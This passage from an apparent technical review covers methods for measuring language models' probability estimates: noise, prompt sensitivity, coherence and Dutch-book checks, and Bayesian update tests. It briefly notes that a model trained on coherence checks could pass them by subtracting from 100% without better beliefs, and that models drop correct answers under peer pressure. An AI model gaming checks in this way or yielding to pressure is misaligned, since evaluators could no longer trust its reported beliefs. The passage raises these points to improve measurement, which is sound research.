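The average of five independent readings has a fifth of the noise variance, which raises the reliability to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.002), or about 0.95. This works fully only if every reading has its own wording and its own reasoning. With the variances above, five readings can give three different results:

| How the researcher takes five readings | Remaining noise variance | Reliability |
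|---|---|---|
| One wording, one chain of reasoning, five answers | 0.0068 | 0.85 |
| One wording, five chains, one answer each | 0.0036 | 0.92 |
| Five wordings, each with its own chain | 0.0020 | 0.95 |

Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem either. When Messing compared chatbots using a single judge and a single prompt, the 95% confidence intervals narrowed as the number of comparisons grew, but they were centred on the average for that one set-up. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

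A noise variance of 0.01 is realistic for forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten forecasts per question from GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity, and the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.142. A noisy forecast's expected Brier score is the score of its long-run average plus the noise variance. Averaging ten independent forecasts removes nine tenths of that variance, so a drop of 0.010 implies a noise variance of about 0.011. Some of this variance may come from differences in the search results.

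Noise also made the forecasts look less coherent. Averaging repeated readings cut the squared error between forecasts for claims and their negations by 76%. A researcher who tests coherence with single readings may therefore mistake what is mostly noise for incoherent beliefs.

Low reliability also limits how strongly a readout can correlate with anything else. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with something measured perfectly. For two noisy readouts, the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two answer formats with reliabilities of 0.50 would correlate at no more than about 0.50 even if they measured the same belief.

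### Why temperature zero hides noise

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so repeated answers usually agree. Suppose a model asked for a percentage gives "60" a probability of 0.30, "65" 0.28 and "70" 0.27, with the rest on higher numbers. At temperature zero it answers 60 every time, even though 70% of its probability is on higher numbers and a trivial change to the prompt could make 65 the top choice. Messing points out that a long chain of reasoning can make this worse, because early word choices become fixed even if they don't represent the range of answers the model could have reached.

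*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) repeated its prompts and got identical outputs from some models, a correlation of 1.00. It reported this only as "code-stability", because it had not tested alternative versions of the questions.

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the computer processes together, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest probability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

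Token probabilities vary for the same reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where credences in uncertain claims usually lie.

Temperature zero helps isolate the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* used ten random seeds with one wording to measure sampling noise, then 30 wordings at temperature zero to measure sensitivity to the prompt. But if the model reasons before it answers, each new wording also starts a new chain of reasoning, and this method can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the new reasoning.

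### An audit of five prompts

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also used temperature zero and a fixed seed, so its results show the effect of the prompt, not sampling. It tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five prompts. For the ten models trained to follow instructions, it measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy across four of the prompts, excluding one that had caused scoring errors.

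In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the gap was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 50 for Mistral-7B and 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The correlation between model size and the gap ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 across the benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. One of the prompts included three worked examples, so the gaps probably overstate the effect of rewording alone.

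The audit also asked the models to state their confidence both as a decimal and as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the five main models answered only 16 to 29% of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. All five were overconfident in both formats, and for four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points between formats. The finding that the models are overconfident is therefore more reliable than any exact credence.

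Some prompts produced almost no usable numbers. With one, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies about film reviews. With three others, the rate ranged from 29% to 100% across the benchmarks. A researcher who averaged only the readable answers would lose almost all the data from the first prompt, perhaps without noticing.

These results may not apply to larger models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and the wording of requests for confidence and found that larger models gave more stable answers. The models in Messing's MMLU test, which answered about 84% of questions correctly, also varied little between wordings. Researchers should measure sensitivity to wording on the model they plan to use.

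### Whether the credence belongs to the model or to one run

Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment that kept the wording the same and varied only the reasoning. They used 30 cases from each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a survey experiment had the higher average result. For each case, the model wrote five passages of reasoning at a temperature of 1. The prompt asked how likely the claim was but did not tell the model to commit to a number. They then branched each passage into five continuations and asked for a probability in each. This gave 750 probabilities per task for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

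The shared passage typically explained about half the variance among credences for the same case. The other half includes both randomness in choosing the final number and the effect of further reasoning after the passage, because the request for a probability also told the model to reason first.

The passages also influenced decisions. In a second experiment, the model wrote 20 passages per case and responded to 16 prompts after each, three asking for probabilities and 13 for decisions. Smolin and Wilder used the probabilities to predict the decisions, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when the probabilities and decisions followed the same passage, but predictions across different passages usually still had some success. Different runs of a model therefore seem to share part of a belief, while the reasoning in each run also affects its stated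 probabilities and decisions.

This makes it unclear whose belief the researcher has measured. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, defined by its trained weights, from an instance, the model together with the text in its context window. If the researcher wants the model's belief, differences between chains of reasoning are noise, and the researcher should average over many chains. If the researcher wants the belief of one run, its reasoning helped produce that belief, so the researcher should keep the chain fixed and repeat only the final question. In the worked example, counting differences between chains as signal raises the reliability of a single reading from 0.80 to (0.04 + 0.004) / 0.05, or 0.88.

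In the interest-rate example, the posterior of 75% is specific to the run that wrote that page of reasoning, and another run might have ended at 55%. A researcher studying how a chatbot treated a particular user needs the credence from that user's run, but one claiming that reasoning makes the model more confident of a rate cut needs an average over many runs. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether the single run or the model as a whole really holds the belief. They also ran the branching experiment on only two models, so the share explained by reasoning may differ in others.

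### Asking again in the same conversation

Kim, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when a model repeatedly answers the same question with its earlier answers in view (*From Drift to Coherence*, ICML 2026). They told Llama-3.1-8B to list 100 answers to a multiple-choice question, drawing each one independently from its own probabilities. Before each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option. They call this procedure prompted predictive resampling.

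The model receives no new information about the question while it writes the list, so its probabilities should not move in a predictable direction. This is an example of the martingale property, which requires a rational agent's expected future credence to equal its current credence. On a question from a commonsense test, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

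Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the list with a few "seed" answers, obtained by asking the model the question in the ordinary way. They suggest that earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, since a list of only As indicates more certainty than a mixture of As and Cs, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is not fully clear.

They interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it can't express at the start. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because the probabilities can evidently settle on less accurate answers than the model gives when asked directly. Llama answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from the list without seeds. Adding five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%.

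Kim and colleagues also trained models to drift less. Their self-consistency loss penalises the model when its probabilities for an answer near the start of the list differ from those for an answer a few places later. The later probabilities serve as a fixed target. This training substantially reduced drift in Llama and OLMo-3-7B on three sets of questions.

Calibration did not always improve when drift fell. Before the training, seeds made Llama's probabilities more stable, but its calibration error on the commonsense questions rose from 0.127 without seeds to 0.152 with one and 0.197 with five. After the training, the error with five seeds was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for direct questions to the original model. On a set of science questions, however, the trained model with one seed had an error of 0.194, compared with 0.125 for direct questions. Kim and colleagues warn that the martingale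 property is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but does not guarantee calibration. They also warn that their training stabilises a model's probabilities whether or not its answers are correct.

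## Checking credences against one another

A model may consistently assign a 60% probability to a rate cut and also 60% to no cut. Averaging repeated readings doesn't remove this conflict. Coherence checks look for such conflicts by comparing the model's answers to related questions, and they need no answer key.

### The rules

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models against ten rules. The table shows nine of them, each with forecasts that break it. The tenth extends the conditional probability rule to three claims. P(A | B) is the credence in A given that B is true.

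| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Cut 60%, no cut 60% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Cut "before the end of next year" 60%, "by 31 December next year" 50% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Cut by June 40%, cut by December 35% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Recession 30%, recession and cut 35% |
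| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | Cut 60%, cut or recession 55% |
| Conjunction with disjunction | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Cut 60%, recession 30%, either 65%, both 40% |
| Disjunction in two parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Cut 60%, recession without a cut 10%, either 80% |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B \| A) | Recession 30%, cut if there is a recession 90%, both 20% |
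| Total probability | P(A) = P(A \| B) × P(B) + P(A \| not B) × (1 − P(B)) | Recession 30%, cut if there is one 90%, cut if there isn't 50%, cut 75% |

In the last row, the first three forecasts imply a chance of 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70, or 62%, which is 13 points below the direct forecast of 75%. The mistake could be in the direct forecast or in any of the other three, because a failed check shows only that no single set of beliefs fits all the answers.

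Rules that require an exact value are harder to satisfy than rules that set a range. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to a cut and 30% to a recession, the conjunction rule allows any probability from 0 to 30% for both together. If the model also assigns a probability of 90% to a cut given a recession, the conditional probability rule allows only 27%.

### Writing the related questions

Forecasting questions come with detailed conditions for deciding the outcome, so negating one takes more than adding "not". For example, one question about whether SpaceX would land people on Mars also required someone to walk on the surface, so its negation must be true if people land but nobody leaves the craft.

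Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the negations, conjunctions and other variants. For rules that involve two separate claims, a model scored 2,000 pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant. This avoided questions such as how much SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relationship. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

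If that last filter misses a bad negation, a coherent model will fail the check. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) avoided this problem by dividing a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and asking about every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. The relations between these events follow from arithmetic, so nobody has to judge the wording.

### Turning a conflict into a profit

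Suppose a model assigns 60% to a cut and 60% to no cut, and will trade bets at those prices. Each bet pays 1 if its claim comes true. A trader sells the model both bets for 1.20. Exactly one claim comes true, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whatever the bank does. If both credences were 40%, the trader would buy both bets for 0.80 and collect 1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at a model's credences, that guarantees a trader a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can find one exactly when the credences fit no probability distribution.

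A trader who sells a thousand of each bet keeps 200 instead of 0.20, so the size of the profit does not yet measure how incoherent the model is. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only to test whether credences are coherent or not. That test is too strict for noisy credences, which are almost never exactly coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar solve this by capping the total stake at 1. The trader can then sell only half of each bet, for a profit of 0.10. Each of the two credences also has to move by 0.10 to reach the nearest coherent pair, 50% and 50%. For larger sets of questions too, the largest guaranteed profit equals the largest change that any credence needs to reach the closest coherent set.

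In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The probabilities of the two parts add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a trader who buys a third of a bet on each part and sells a third of a bet on the whole makes about 0.011 for certain.

### Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues instead limit the profit by letting prices move as the trader trades. They imagine a market whose opening prices are the model's credences. The trader moves each price and earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happened, minus the logarithm of the old one. Moving a claim's price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, if the claim is true, and loses log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, if it is false.

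Each choice of new prices gives the trader a total gain or loss for every way the questions could turn out together. The lowest of these is the worst-case total for that choice. The score for a set of credences is the highest worst-case total that any choice of prices can achieve.

With 60% for a cut and 60% for no cut, the best choice is to move both prices to 0.5. If the bank cuts, the trader loses log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, on the first claim and gains log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, on the second. The profit is 0.041, and it is the same if the bank doesn't cut. For any credence a in a claim and b in its negation, the score is

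score = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

The formula's logarithms give more weight to conflicts near 0 and 100%. For a claim and its negation, credences of 50% and 60% sum to 110%, and credences of 89% and 1% sum to 90%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the formula gives the first pair a score of 0.010 and the second a score of 0.057.

A conditional question such as "Will the bank cut if there is a recession?" can't be settled if no recession comes, so by convention a bet on it then earns nothing. The three possible outcomes are a recession with a cut, a recession without one, and no recession. Most of the ten rules have no neat formula, so a computer searches for the best prices. All the scores are profits in the same unit, so they can be averaged across rules.

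A set of answers fails a check if its score is 0.01 or more, roughly the score for giving a statement a 50% probability and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions and 52% of those on news questions.

Noise may explain many of those failures. If each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a perfectly coherent model's measured credences for a claim and its negation will add up to less than 90% or more than 110% about 48% of the time.

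### Coherence and forecasting accuracy

The questions were about events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the study. Paleka and colleagues therefore knew the outcomes and could compare each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
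|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The forecasters were built on only eight models, so the individual correlations are uncertain. The correlation for the negation check changed sign between the two sets of questions. A second metric, which measures how many standard deviations the answers are from coherence, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

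The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These error rates predicted the Brier scores almost as well as the models' combined arbitrage scores did.

The models in that study are two years old, but Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer ones. They asked about stock returns on 100 occasions and ranked the models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two. Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Some of the models' training data may have included the actual returns, which would distort their accuracy.

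Andrews and Sarkar also showed that incoherence depends on the prompt and the questions. Adding a news headline about the company raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence considerably, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. Adding questions about further events can never lower their measure, so two models' scores are comparable only if both models answered the same questions in the same format.

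### One format or two

Zhu and Griffiths had already found in 2024 that language models often violate basic rules of probability across related questions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked whether the problem was large enough to be worth training away. Before the test, Dragonevskiy set a threshold: if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model and format, the project would end. (The threshold was in a dated file, not an external registry, and the paper has had no outside peer review.)

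The test covered four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and used token probabilities as the readout. The claims were about capitals, mountain heights, invented objects and similar subjects. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, all below the threshold, so incoherence within a single format counted as negligible.

The pooled median hid a serious problem with negation. In the Russian yes-or-no format, the smallest model's median profit on negation was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50. A profit that high means the model gave nearly 100% to both a claim and its negation, or nearly 0% to both.

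In an analysis planned after the results were in, Dragonevskiy compared each claim in the Russian yes-or-no format with the same claim in an English true-or-false format. The average profit, which is half the gap between the two credences, was between 0.02 and 0.15 depending on the model, so the average gaps were about 4 to 30 percentage points. Language and answer format changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent on capitals, but on mountain heights and river lengths, its median profits in the negation and paraphrase checks were 0.43 and 0.48.

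Comparing formats also exposed faults in the readout. In the first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted some answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run. The filter for replies with too much probability outside the permitted tokens missed the error, because the model was putting its probability on permitted tokens. When credences conflict this badly, researchers should check the readout for faults before they conclude anything about the model.

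### Total probability in medical cases

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the total probability rule to diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Their paper builds on earlier tests of whether models' credences obey the axioms of probability, including one by Freedman and Toni (2025).

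For each patient, the model first estimated the probability of the condition without being given one of the patient's attributes. It then estimated that probability for each possible value of the attribute, and how likely each value was. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of heart disease for a patient of unknown age, 50% if the patient is over 65 and 20% if not, and rates the two age groups equally likely. The estimates for the two groups average 35%, so the error is 5 points, or 17% of the original estimate. Yamin and colleagues report the median of this relative error.

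Even a good statistical model won't satisfy the rule exactly, so a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, served as a baseline. It was trained to predict the true probabilities with and without the extra attribute. Its two sets of predictions don't have to be consistent with each other, so its error measures how much incoherence ordinary estimation produces. The language models' errors were typically much larger, and no model was consistently the best. The comparison is demanding because the random forest had learned from the true frequencies in the data.

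Models that did well when Yamin and colleagues compared the models' credences with their decisions did not necessarily do well on this test of total probability. The researchers don't regard that as a contradiction, since a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the stated 30% misreports the model's belief.

### Neighbouring facts

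The checks so far use questions with a strict logical link. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used looser links, testing whether a model that answers one question correctly also knows related facts. One of their questions was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). Related questions might cover the rest of his career.

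They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time. For each, a language model proposed neighbouring facts of three kinds: things one would need to know first, things that follow from the fact, and things on the same theme. After automatic checks and review by experts, about eight neighbours per fact remained. The tested model answered each main question 30 times and each neighbour 10 times. The score is

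score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for the neighbours

If a model always gets the main question right, and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. If the model always gets even one neighbour wrong, the score is zero.

Xu and colleagues then put the models under pressure, for example by showing them other agents that agreed on a wrong answer. They used only questions that the model had previously answered correctly all 30 times. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 25.7% on the 35% of these questions with the lowest neighbour scores, and by 16.0% on the 35% with the highest. The results for the other three models were similar. Repeating a question could not have revealed this difference, because the model's answers were equally consistent in both groups.

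Researchers can use Xu and colleagues' method to find facts that a model is likely to abandon under pressure, but not to test whether its credences obey the laws of probability. A low score doesn't show incoherence, because someone can know who held an office in 2012 and nothing else about him without violating those laws. Computing the score also requires the correct answers, so researchers can't use it to check forecasts or contested claims.

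### What a pass is worth

A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, since 50% and 50% add to 100%. It also passes six more of the ten checks, including paraphrase, conjunction and total probability. It fails only the two conditional probability checks and the check that splits a disjunction into two parts, where 50% would have to equal 50% plus 50%. On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations between arbitrage score and accuracy. A researcher who can run only a few checks should include at least one that a constant answer fails.

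Training can make a model's credences consistent without making them accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against its credences. The median profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell from 0.24 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on simple chains of reasoning dropped to chance. Some credences had collapsed to 50%, and others had become extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Also rewarding accuracy on known facts largely prevented the collapse.

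A model can also score well when its confidence is extreme. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit of almost zero and was nearly certain of most of its answers. Credences near 0 and 100% satisfy most of the rules as long as the underlying yes-or-no answers don't contradict each other, even if the model has no good reason to be so sure.

A coherent set of credences can be entirely false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can make a guaranteed profit from that forecaster's prices, but anyone who bets against them will almost certainly win.

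The model may also recognise that the questions are related. If it sees a claim and its negation in the same conversation, it can answer 60% to one and subtract to get 40% for the other, so the second answer adds no information. Asking in separate conversations prevents the model from reusing its first answer. But a model trained on coherence checks could still learn to answer "Will the bank not cut?" by estimating the probability of a cut and subtracting it from 100%. Its answers would then be consistent even if its credence in a cut was poor.

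Researchers can guard against this by keeping some types of check out of training. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts from GPT-4o-mini to satisfy particular rules. The adjusted forecasts did better on those rules, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate.

### Why the correlation doesn't turn a score into accuracy

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 10% chance that it won't, while another gives 10% and 90%. Both forecasters are coherent, so each has an arbitrage score of zero. If the bank cuts rates, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81.

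Coherence and accuracy can correlate strongly across models, even though a coherent model can be inaccurate, because more capable models tend to be better at both. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of their result. A coherence score is then evidence of general ability, but it becomes unreliable for a model that differs from those in the study, especially one trained to be coherent.

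Models that differ greatly in coherence can also differ little in accuracy. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A correlation between averages also doesn't show which of a single model's forecasts to trust.

The one guaranteed link between coherence and accuracy is weak. Moving a set of incoherent credences to the nearest coherent set improves their average Brier score whatever happens. If 60% for a cut and 60% for no cut both become 50%, the average falls from 0.26 to 0.25. An individual forecast can still get worse. If the bank cuts, the score of the forecast for a cut rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

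*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* shows that this repair can do little to improve accuracy. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every violation when it revised the forecasts, but it made the Brier score 4% worse. A model fine-tuned for the task left some violations in place and improved the score by 9.3%. It could also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement was only 2.7%.

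## Checking the posterior against the model's own prior and likelihoods

A model's credences can be coherent both before and after it reads a piece of evidence, even if they changed far too much. To test the size of the change, a researcher also has to ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The researcher then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from the model's prior and these likelihoods, and compares it with the posterior the model reports.

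### Four questions and one calculation

Suppose the claim is that a recession will begin next year, and the evidence is that unemployment has risen three months in a row. The researcher asks the model four questions, each in a separate context window.

| Question | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a recession? | Prior | 0.30 |
| If a recession is coming, how likely is such a rise in unemployment? | Likelihood if the claim is true | 0.80 |
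| If no recession is coming, how likely is such a rise? | Likelihood if the claim is false | 0.40 |
| Unemployment has risen three months in a row. How likely is a recession? | Posterior | 0.60 |

Bayes' rule turns the first three answers into an implied posterior:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46

The model's stated posterior of 0.60 is 14 points higher than its own prior and likelihoods imply. In log odds, the expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69. The observed update is log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.30/0.70), or 1.25, which is almost twice as large.

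If the questions are all in one conversation, the model could calculate 0.46 from its earlier answers. The order of the questions can also affect its answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and a Claude model reported with those implied by Bayes' rule, in a scenario about doctors, nurses and gender. Both models came close to the implied values, but changing the order of the questions substantially changed the posteriors they reported.

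Extreme likelihoods make the check uninformative. If a model assigns zero probability to the evidence if the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is infinite. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero, so the check can't distinguish a careful update from a crude rule.

Very specific evidence causes a similar problem. A model might give an exact news article a probability of 2% if a recession is coming and 1% if not. If the model rounds to whole percentages, the ratio before rounding could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Researchers can avoid this by describing the evidence more broadly ("unemployment rose") or by using token probabilities.

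The check also doesn't suit a model's own reasoning. It would require asking the model how likely it was to write a particular page of argument if the central bank is going to cut rates, which isn't a sensible question. For reasoning, researchers have to rely on tests that use only the prior and the posterior.

### Which of the four numbers is wrong

A failed check doesn't show which answer is faulty. If the model had put the chance of rising unemployment without a recession at 0.30 instead of 0.40, the implied posterior would be 0.53, and half the discrepancy would disappear. A value of 0.23 would remove it completely, as would a prior of 0.43. Raising the chance of rising unemployment in a recession would not be enough, because even a value of 1 gives an implied posterior of only 0.52.

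If each of the four readings has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the observed and expected updates has a standard deviation of about 0.69 in log odds, so noise alone could produce the difference of 0.56 in the example. Averaging ten independent readings of each number would cut the standard deviation to about 0.22, and a difference of 0.56 would then be hard to dismiss as noise.

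When a model's stated posterior differs from the one calculated with Bayes' rule, the error may be in the prior or likelihoods rather than the stated posterior. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates deviate from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap, for several ways of getting a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on the tasks the credences were for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. In the recession example, the model might be right about 0.60 and wrong about how often unemployment rises in good years. Changing its answer to 0.46 would then make its forecast worse.

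*From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests the opposite. Without reasoning, the models in that study neither kept their probabilities consistent nor reliably calculated simple posteriors. On two experiment-design tasks, the gap between the probabilities that each model and a Bayesian reference gave the right answer grew to more than 30 percentage points. The two studies probably disagree because this reference used correct likelihoods, while Chen and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the models' own likelihoods, and exact calculation helps only if the inputs are good.

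A poor prior doesn't count as a failure in this check, because researchers calculate the implied posterior from the model's own prior. It does count when they compare the model's posterior with an objectively correct one. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models the results of biased coin flips and found that the models updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule, with most deviations coming from badly calibrated priors. Such a model could give wrong forecasts and still pass this check.

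### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A single update provides little evidence, so researchers need a score that covers many updates. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues proposed the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates in log odds. It is 1 if a plot of observed against expected updates forms a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

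The researchers tested base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. They measured the probability that a model gave to the words of a sentence. In one example, the text opens with a remark about literary styles and continues "My favourite author is". The prior is the probability of "William Shakespeare" relative to "Jane Austen" at that point. For the posterior, the researchers insert "I prefer reading social observers" before the sentence about the favourite author. For the likelihoods, they name one of the authors first and record the probability of the words "social observers". Comparing two authors at a time avoids the need to list every author the speaker might prefer.

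GPT-4o wrote the materials, which covered ten categories. Each category had at least five options (authors, for example), 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation openings. This gave 6,460 comparisons per model. Imran and colleagues used separate instances of the model for the priors, likelihoods and posteriors. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
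|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across five model families, larger models had higher BCCs (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91). The BCC also rose with scores on four of six general benchmarks. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions, so these results may not apply to current chatbots.

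The slope measures how much the observed update grows, on average, when the expected update grows by one unit. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1, but the models' slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. Their updates were therefore less than half as large as their own likelihoods implied, even where the BCC was above 0.7.

These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. Suppose a model's log odds always move 40% as far as they should. If its prior is 0.50 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7.4, its log odds should rise by 2, to a posterior of 0.88. They rise by only 0.8, to a posterior of 0.69. The model's BCC is still 1 because its updates are always proportional to the expected ones.

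Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models under-updated, though they found that the slope was lower for improbable evidence. Error in the likelihoods may be part of the reason, because it spreads out the expected updates but not the observed ones, which flattens the fitted line. If such error caused all the scatter, dividing the slope by the square of the BCC would recover the true slope. For the largest Qwen model, that gives 0.48 / 0.743², or 0.87, so its true slope could be anywhere between 0.48 and 0.87. That is still below 1, but perhaps not by much. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the same calculation gives more than 1, so error in the likelihoods could account for the whole shortfall.

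*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to games in which players have incomplete information. The coefficient fell as the games went on, both for the beliefs the models stated and for those the researchers read from inside the network. A model may therefore handle a single piece of evidence well but do badly as more evidence accumulates.

### What an average error misses

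Instead of correlation, Imran and colleagues tried measuring the average squared difference between the observed and expected updates, but rejected it as their main score. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero even though it has learned nothing. Raising the temperature can also lower the error, because it flattens the probabilities.

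They suspect that the choice of score explains a conflicting result. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, but they used an error-based score, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions.

The next table applies three measures to invented models. The first four models have expected updates of −2, −1, 1 and 2 in log odds. The error is the root mean squared difference between observed and expected updates.

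| Behaviour | Correlation | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates exactly as it should | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves 40% as far as it should | 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Adds 1 to every update | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repeats its prior | Undefined | 0 | 1.58 |
| Answers 50% to every question | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |

No single column distinguishes all five, so researchers should report all three measures, along with the spread of the expected updates, which is zero for the model that always answers 50%.

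Researchers should also correlate the stated and implied updates rather than the stated and implied posteriors. Both posteriors contain the prior, so a model that ignored all evidence and repeated its prior would still show a high correlation between them if its priors varied widely.

### Separating sycophancy from evidence

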